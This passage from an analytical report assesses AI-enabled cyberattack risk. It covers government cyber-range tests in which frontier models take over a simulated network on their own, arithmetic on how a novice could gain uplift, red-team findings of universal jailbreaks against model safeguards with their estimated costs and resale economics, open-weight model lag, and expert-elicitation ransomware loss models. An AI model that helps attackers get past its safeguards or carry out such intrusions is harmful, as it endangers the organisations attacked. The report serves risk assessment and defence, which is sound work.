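Even so, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was much wider on the cyber range than in Irregular's tests, where Sol, the older model, was only six points behind on simulated network attacks. Small differences in reliability grow over a long attack. A model that completes 94 per cent of steps would get through 30 in a row only about 16 per cent of the time if it could not recover from a failure, while one that completes every step would always finish. The range results and Irregular's figures come from different tests, so this calculation is only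 an illustration, but it shows why a set of tasks can miss a difference that is obvious on a range.

The Astra models succeeded with only an objective to work from. According to AISI, they treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. A person who lacks the skill to invent a technique could therefore, at least in principle, have a model invent one.

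Several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a comparable real company:

- AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The range had automated security software but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI treats the starting point as equivalent to an attacker who is already inside.
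- One of the protections built into Windows was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026.

The unintended starting point mainly weakens the evidence that a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Zero Energy shows that the Astra models could take over a well-protected network from inside it, but it is weaker evidence that they could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

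The Zero Energy network is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems, real users or forgotten, outdated equipment. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a larger network would take longer to explore but would also offer more mistakes to exploit. The models also worked without internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI considers the results a minimum, since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve on them.

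AISI believes the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models at its Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against "hardened" (well-protected) targets. Irregular, however, reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. For example, a network that follows many good practices but has nobody monitoring it might count as hardened under one definition and not under another.

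AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. It is inefficient to measure progress by spending five months building a range that a new model solves on first use, and AISI now has the same problem with its hardest range that it already had with its longest tasks. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their risks.

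### From a capable model to a capable novice

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Its results might seem to imply that a novice could use a model to take over the same network, since a model that needs only a goal requires no skill from the person who supplies it. An attacker at OC1, the lowest level of RAND's scale, has several days and up to $1,000, which would be enough for five median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra.

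The inference is sound only if several other things are true. The novice must be able to get the model without effective safeguards, run it properly and gain a foothold in a target. The model must then perform against that target roughly as it did in the test. These conditions can be written as a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

chance that a novice succeeds = chance of getting the model × chance of running it properly × chance of gaining a foothold × chance that the model succeeds from there

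Suppose the four probabilities are 30, 50, 40 and 25 per cent. These figures are invented, but none looks especially pessimistic. The novice would then succeed 1.5 per cent of the time, even with a model that solved its test range in every run.

The chance of success in a single attempt understates the risk, because a novice can move on to another target. The first two probabilities depend mostly on the person, so they change little with repeated attempts. In the example, 15 per cent of novices could get the model and run it. Each of them would have a 10 per cent chance against any one target and, if the outcomes were independent, an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. About 13 per cent of all novices would then succeed somewhere. Each novice able to run the model would gain a foothold in about eight of the 20 targets, and eight runs at $168 would cost around $1,340,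 slightly more than an OC1 budget and far less than the $10,000 available at OC2. If the same defence stopped the model at every target, extra attempts would help much less.

Access is the condition that attackers are least likely to meet with an Astra model today, because the public version has safeguards that AISI's version lacked. Access is also more likely to change than the other conditions, since other developers may release equally capable models with weaker controls.

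The evidence on whether a novice could run the model is mixed. RAND's researchers used instructions that required no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and a larger token budget requires only money. But in Zero Energy, experts chose a narrow, technically precise objective, set up the agent and gave it a working environment. A novice who wants to "hack a company" may not know what to ask for, although a chatbot could help them write a usable instruction. Poor instructions held back many of the undergraduates in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, and those students knew more about security than a novice does. No published range test has given the agent to untrained people and counted how many got it to work.

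AISI's ranges began after the attacker had gained a foothold, by design or by mistake, so they did not test that stage. An attacker can buy tested access to a company's network, but in 2023 it cost thousands of dollars, many times the cost of the AI run. That would put the whole attack beyond an OC1 budget. A novice could instead look for an organisation that has left something exposed, which costs little but gives the attacker less choice of victim.

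The probability that a model would succeed against a real target is the hardest of these to estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median of 15.4 hours in which nobody was looking for it, and Irregular's evasion scores suggest that defenders would often have detected its predecessor. Active defence could make a large difference. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes a test of 18 American and Chinese models, in which the best could go from initial access to full control of a network without human direction. Defences designed to counter AI attackers cut the models' success by more than 95 per cent, though Booz Allen has a commercial interest in that figure too. Most organisations do not yet have such defences, and attackers could adapt once they became common.

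Many real targets are also probably easier than Zero Energy, since most ransomware incidents result from basic lapses. A novice only needs a model that can defeat a badly run company. The Last Ones, an easier range that models completed months earlier, may therefore be more relevant to novices than Zero Energy.

Even if all four conditions hold, the result is only a success rate, and uplift also depends on how often a novice would succeed without AI. A novice without AI would presumably almost never take over a network like Zero Energy, but sometimes gets into a poorly protected one with ordinary tools. Taking over a network also doesn't guarantee that the attacker will profit from it or avoid arrest.

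Skilled attackers face fewer of these obstacles because they know what to ask for, often already have access and infrastructure, and can step in when an agent gets stuck. An organised group could also run many agents at once, each on a different network, so its gain might come mainly from more attacks rather than a higher success rate. The Zero Energy results are therefore at least as relevant to professional criminals and states as to novices. However, without a comparison with human experts on the same range, they do not show how much faster or more successful those attackers would become.

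## Red-teaming, safeguards and access to capable models

AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off. An attacker who wants the same performance has to defeat those safeguards, get a less restricted version, or wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Much of the evidence on how well safeguards work comes from red-teaming, in which experts act as adversaries.

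### Two uses of red-teaming

Red-teaming is sometimes used to find out what a model can do in expert hands. Experts choose demanding targets, improve the model's tools and instructions, and may step in when it gets stuck. OpenAI relied partly on such tests when it rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level. In a 2025 experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's tools and instructions, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens the original needed. A state or a large criminal group could presumably do similar work, but a novice would need someone else to share the improved tools and instructions.

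Red-teamers also test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to make the model do things its developer forbids. A jailbreak is a method that succeeds, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers usually use several layers of safeguards. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. Developers may also ban users who seem malicious.

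Developers commission some red-teaming, and government bodies, mainly AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do more. Independent testers, rival companies and researchers who report jailbreaks through bounty programmes also take part. Governments cannot count on early access to new models. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A US presidential order of June 2026 asks companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release. It divides the testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*).

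Testers usually publish whether they found a jailbreak and roughly how much effort it took. They withhold the method, and AISI often withholds the name of the model too, so outsiders can rarely check a result or compare it with others.

### How much effort safeguards take to defeat

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the effort required had risen sharply for some models. AISI's experts jailbroke one model in ten minutes using a publicly known method. For another model, released six months later, they had to develop a new method, and the jailbreak took more than seven hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

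Those times are for safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found other safeguards much easier to defeat. Cyber requests are hard to police because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

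In spring 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its July launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account. The testers had far more access than ordinary users, so these results do not show that a member of the public could do the same.

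*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred, which would put the cheapest at about $140 or less.

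FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's, because its $14,000 figure is only a lower bound and AISI's testers had privileged access. On RAND's scale of operational capacity, $14,000 exceeds the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation but is a small expense at OC3. An OC1 attacker, with $1,000, could afford to jailbreak the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak, but not the best-defended ones.

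Resale could change this, because the cost is per jailbreak and not per attacker. If a criminal spent $14,000 on a working method and sold it to 200 customers, $70 from each would cover the cost. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to run this sort of service. But a developer is more likely to notice a method that many people use, and can then block it if the model is closed. Resale would therefore help novices most with models whose developers are slow to respond.

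### Why the findings are hard to turn into a number

The US government and Anthropic judged the same jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 very differently. Soon after Anthropic released the model in June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, worldwide. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no cyber capability unique to models of that class, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

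The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 19 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company also rejected a hacker's separate claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, arguing that it was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

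Anthropic points out that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and it has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the draft grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it covers, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

Such grades would make jailbreaks easier to compare but would not measure uplift. Estimating uplift requires knowing what share of attackers at each level would get past the safeguards, which expert red-teaming cannot show. A red-team result describes what a few experts achieved against one version of a model in a limited time, and a failure to find a jailbreak does not prove that none exists. AISI also warns that when a model complies with a harmful request, its answer may be wrong or unusable by a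 novice. Hours of expert effort may also become a poor measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Restricted release and vetted access

A developer can also limit who may use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but did not release it to the public, on the grounds that it could become a powerful tool for hackers (The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026)). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

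In June, Anthropic began offering one underlying model in two versions, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed requests on some topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Working with the US government, Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the latest Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

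This arrangement gives approved defenders a capability before most attackers have it. Its success depends on how well Anthropic screens applicants and how well each approved organisation protects its accounts. As more organisations join, more employees could misuse their access and outsiders could take over more accounts.

Restricted release probably offers the least protection against the most capable states. They may be able to steal the model, in some cases by methods that RAND's experts judged infeasible for attackers at OC3 or below, and then run it without the developer's monitoring. Criminals at OC3 are more likely to depend on jailbreaks or an approved user's access, while most novices probably depend on whatever they can buy or download.

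### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Anyone able to run an open-weight model can use it, and nobody can withdraw copies that have been downloaded. Researchers therefore try to measure how many months open models take to match the best closed ones.

AISI's December 2025 estimate of a four-to-eight-month lag was for general ability and used other organisations' data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the lag for cyber ability and also gave figures from AISI's earlier internal tests. The most recent estimate is in the NCSC's post of 1 December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post cites AISI's work for a lag of four to six months.

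| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| NCSC, December 2026, citing AISI | Open-weight models against the frontier | 4 to 6 months |

Only the second and third rows are directly comparable, and they suggest that the cyber lag has shortened. The July figure rests mainly on GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026. On 70 separate cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

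Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model and $46 with GLM-5.2. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 but did not get as far. An OC1 budget would cover 21 runs with GLM-5.2. Attackers who ran GLM-5.2 privately would have to pay for suitable computers, so their costs could be quite different.

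### What a delay does to the distribution

The NCSC expects open models to reach a cyber capability comparable to today's frontier during 2027. Counting forward from the release dates of frontier models gives a similar estimate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models that solved Zero Energy, in early September 2026. If open models lag by four to six months, an equivalent would arrive between January and March 2027. If they lag by eight months, it would arrive in May. Constantin reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an open equivalent of that model would arrive between March and May, or in July with the longer lag.

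Early in the delay, only the developer, its testers, approved defenders and any state that steals the model have the capability. If the developer then releases a version with safeguards, attackers who can find or buy a jailbreak gain it too. Once an open model catches up, the possible users include most of the roughly one million attackers whom Halstead and Righetti place at OC1. If one in a hundred OC1 attackers could run it effectively, about 10,000 people would gain the capability, at least ten times the estimated number of OC3 attackers.

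By that time, the best closed models will have improved again. If their time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, an open model four to seven months behind could handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the frontier model could. Well-resourced attackers could therefore keep their lead over novices even as both became more dangerous. If frontier progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in ability.

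Defenders can use the delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. If Glasswing members find a vulnerability and the software's maker patches it before open models can exploit it, the delay protects everyone who installs the patch but does little for organisations that don't. An open model might then fail against a well-run bank but succeed against a small manufacturer that hasn't updated its systems in a year.

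### Objections to measuring the lag by benchmarks

The measured lag between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the test. AISI's general estimate was four months on an index of well-known benchmarks and eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests the difference may arise because developers behind the frontier put more effort into doing well on popular benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

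Kimi K3, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, is a clear example of the difficulty. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Judged by first success, it lagged about three months behind Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range. But the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. In a separate test of building exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. That gap can't be measured in months until an open model closes it.

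Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly attributes the remaining gap less to cybersecurity knowledge than to reliability over long operations. An attacker could make up for low reliability by retrying on a range with no defenders, but failed attempts on a real network might alert defenders.

Past lags may also be a poor guide to future ones. Researchers can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up, so the figures leave out advances that no open model has yet matched. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Another uncertainty is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The Decoder reports that a US official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits.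 Safeguards on the original model would presumably keep most of its best answers about hacking out of the training data. If that is the explanation, stronger safeguards on closed models would also slow the spread of cyber capability to open ones.

The tests overstate the lag for many attackers in other ways too. AISI did little to improve the open models' performance, whereas a skilled attacker could adapt one for hacking. The agencies also tested the American closed models with their safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Someone who cannot jailbreak a closed model may already get more help from a weaker open one.

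A June 2026 article in Lawfare questions the value of restricting Mythos, given the progress of open models. It cites an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an earlier model, was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models only one or two months older, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi K3's failures on exploits suggest that this weakness persisted, so the restrictions on Mythos probably kept a valuable capability from attackers for a time.

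Many attacks require much less than a frontier model. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, as TechInformed reports, so attackers who choose such targets can now get a model capable of attacking them.

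## Expert elicitation and numerical risk models

To weigh AI-enabled cyberattacks against other risks, a company or government would need to know how much more damage attackers will do in a year because of AI. Trials show what some people gained from an AI model, and cyber ranges show what a model can do alone, but neither measures this added damage. Calculating it requires quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many more attacks a criminal gang would launch if it had a capable agent. Nobody can run a controlled trial on a leading state's intelligence services or with an AI model that does not exist yet. Assessors therefore ask specialists to estimate the missing numbers.

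### How a Delphi study works

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from specialists. The usual precedent is nuclear safety. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

The best-known form of expert elicitation is the Delphi study, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, and the experts revise their answers. Anonymity helps people change their minds and limits a senior colleague's influence on the group. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars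 an hour.

SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers as a group and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between those limits. For example, an expert might put the chance of completing one step of an attack at 40 to 80 per cent, with a best guess of 65 per cent, and be 70 per cent confident in that range. SaferAI asks for the confidence separately because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

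SaferAI first tried expert elicitation on a single quantity, the probability that attackers succeed in developing malware. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate this probability for attackers using AI of various abilities, assuming it was 25 per cent without AI. Murray and colleagues argue that early risk models have to rely heavily on such judgements, but hope that better benchmarks and uplift studies will make later models less dependent on them.

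### A yearly loss from ransomware

The full report by Murray and colleagues, published in December 2025, covers nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to the theft of weapons designs by a leading state. Combining every type of attacker, target and method would have given 560 scenarios, according to the companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues. The researchers kept those that were plausible, common in past data and likely to change with AI.

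Each scenario's expected yearly harm is the product of the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The worked example is the ransomware scenario, which has a baseline of ten groups attacking medium-sized companies.

The number of attempts is harder to estimate, so Murray and colleagues use three methods. Ten people could manage about 150 attempts a year, given how long an attack takes. Working back from the number of successful attacks in police and industry data gives 350, and working back from the dozen ransoms a year that a group might need to stay motivated gives 400. They settle on 200, giving more weight to the first method. The two higher estimates assume that about 10 per cent of attempts succeed, but the risk model uses 6.4 per cent. At that rate, the two estimates would be roughly 550 and 625.

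The 6.4 per cent comes from dividing the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attacker has to complete every step, and each percentage in the table assumes the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues treat the preparation as certain to succeed.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
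| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering data | 90% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 90% |
| Taking the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

A success costs the victim about $815,000. Of this, $165,000 is the average ransom, on the assumption that 30 per cent of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. The other $650,000 is the cost of recovery, including lost business and staff time, so most of the harm is not income for the attackers. The baseline is therefore:

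10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

These figures imply that each group succeeds about 13 times a year, whereas LockBit's affiliates averaged about three victims. A busy group of ten could well exceed that average, but the baseline could still be several times too high.

### Adding AI to the calculation

Murray and colleagues then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. They measure ability with Cybench and with BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. They rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask, for example, how likely a group would be to get into a network if a particular task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. The answers for easy and hard tasks form a scale for converting a benchmark score into a level of risk. In principle, anyone can place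 a new AI model on the scale without convening another panel.

The conversion is rough because AI models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an OpenAI agent that had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

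The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion led by superforecasters between them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used only simulated experts. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

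They ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario too. The first two rows of the table give the published central values. The other rows are products of the published values for each step and cost, as in the baseline.

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
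| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | About $100 million | About $260 million | About $600 million |

With the AI of October 2025, the chance of success rises by about 70 per cent, and the other factors rise by 20 per cent or less. Together, these changes multiply the expected harm by about 2.5.

Multiplying best guesses is easy to follow, but it hides how unsure the experts are, and Murray and colleagues warn that it is not a sound way to combine the experts' views. They instead convert each expert's ranges into probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 runs, the computer picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Drawing every value from the same expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together,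 so the results include the full range of opinion.

With the AI of October 2025, the most likely harm is $103 million a year, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every task, the most likely harm is $196 million a year and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million is not comparable to the baseline of $102 million, so their similarity does not show that AI adds nothing. The baseline is a simple product, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, in which harm cannot fall below zero but can be many times the best guess. SaferAI measures uplift by comparing averages, which the rare, very high results pull upwards.

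### Results for the nine scenarios

The risk models suggest that the AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Level | Attack | Expected yearly harm | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Invoice fraud by email | Largest increase | Higher |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase | No improvement |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords for sale | Increase | Higher |
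| OC3 | Overloading online services with traffic | Increase | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against medium-sized companies | Increase | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Decrease | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Increase | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Increase | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons maker | Decrease | No improvement |

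The amateurs in the invoice fraud scenario gained most from AI, because the simulated experts thought it could already help to research victims and write convincing emails. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more. The comparison is a poor test of whether AI helps unskilled attackers more, because the scenarios also differ in target and method.

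All four factors contributed, and the most important one varied by scenario. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most, because the simulated experts expected that attacking more often would attract the police and strain the attackers' infrastructure. There was no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware groups to shift to larger companies. For electricity suppliers, the number of attackers rose more for the large target, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

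The two decreases probably don't show that AI made those attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts did argue that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removes the highest values and lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. This flaw may also have reduced the estimated uplift in other scenarios.

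### Disagreement among human and simulated experts

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that probabilities cannot exceed 100 per cent and quantities have no such limit. But the experts also had real differences of opinion. Some expected newcomers to start ransomware businesses with old published code, while others thought that a newcomer without a known name could not make a credible threat. They also disagreed about whether an AI model good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

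A few answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine experts, one such mistake can noticeably change an average.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and in the ransomware scenario the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues accept that their results from simulated experts may be systematically too low, and the other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone. The human panel's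 estimates could instead be the inaccurate ones, since nobody knows the true values.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels by having them estimate how various AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where the true scores were known. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report. Panels based on two leading models were wrong by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, but the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise. The panels therefore relied mostly on information about particular AI models, which would be much less help in predicting what criminals will do.

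Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's two human studies with simulated panels and got similar answers to most questions. They traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and the estimates agreed once the wording was clearer. Experts who seem to disagree about risk may sometimes be interpreting the question differently, which is a reason to publish their reasoning along with their numbers.

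### Objections and SaferAI's replies

The panel was small, consisting of the nine experts who accepted an invitation. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, drew on 46 experts and 22 forecasters. Murray and colleagues reply that few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and that combining several views through a structured procedure limits individual bias. Combining views reduces random errors, but it does not correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

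AI progress has also outpaced the benchmarks. The "state of the art" in the report includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it attempted. Newer models have since taken over AISI's hardest cyber range, so the estimates for AI that solves every benchmark task probably fit current models better than the "state of the art" estimates do. The scale has no values for AI more capable than that. SaferAI chose benchmarks that were far from fully solved and expects to keep updating its risk models, but a harder benchmark would require new expert estimates.

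The benchmarks were a poor match for some factors. Murray and colleagues found none that suited social engineering, and they linked ransom negotiation to Cybench partly because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

The risk models also leave out any improvement in defences and assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time of the report. The second argument is now weaker for the best-protected closed models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets access as a further factor. If only 30 per cent of ransomware groups had unrestricted access and the others stayed at the baseline,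 expected harm would rise from about $100 million to $150 million instead of $260 million.

The specialists who reviewed the baselines also saw finished estimates and might simply have accepted them. To test this, Murray, Barrett and colleagues replaced three of the 12 probabilities in one reviewer's material with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but the test covered only one person, and a planted error is easier to spot than a plausible guess that is wrong.

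Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They publish the numbers so that experts can identify specific points of disagreement, and they consider the results useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Comparing results within one scenario seems reasonable, for example to find the step where AI helps most. Ranking the nine scenarios is less reliable, because part of the difference between them comes from how the simulated experts chose their ranges.

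### Other forecasts of AI-enabled cyber harm

Other forecasters have estimated total losses directly instead of adding up losses from separate attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It includes forecasts of the cybercrime losses that victims will report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table gives the median expert's answers.

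| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts thus expected rapid progress to make losses in 2031 about 52 per cent higher than slow progress would. This is much less than the 2.5-fold increase in the ransomware example, but the two figures have different baselines. SaferAI compares attackers who use AI with attackers who don't, whereas the survey's slow scenario still includes AI that works as a capable assistant. The 52 per cent difference therefore excludes any harm that assistant would already cause.

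Reported losses grew by about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. The rapid-progress forecast of $70 billion in 2031 implies growth of about 22 per cent a year, and the $46 billion forecast implies about 14 per cent. The median expert therefore expected growth to slow however fast AI progressed, but also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if progress was rapid.

These forecasts are mostly about fraud rather than breaking into computers. Many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause of future losses. The FBI's records are of little help in isolating AI's share. Victims attributed $893 million of the 2025 losses, about 4 per cent of the total, to crimes involving AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), which describes the figure as a minimum. Victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

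The same survey asked about a single event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes. The published summary gives no separate probability for cyberattacks, so their share of the 62 per cent cannot be worked out.

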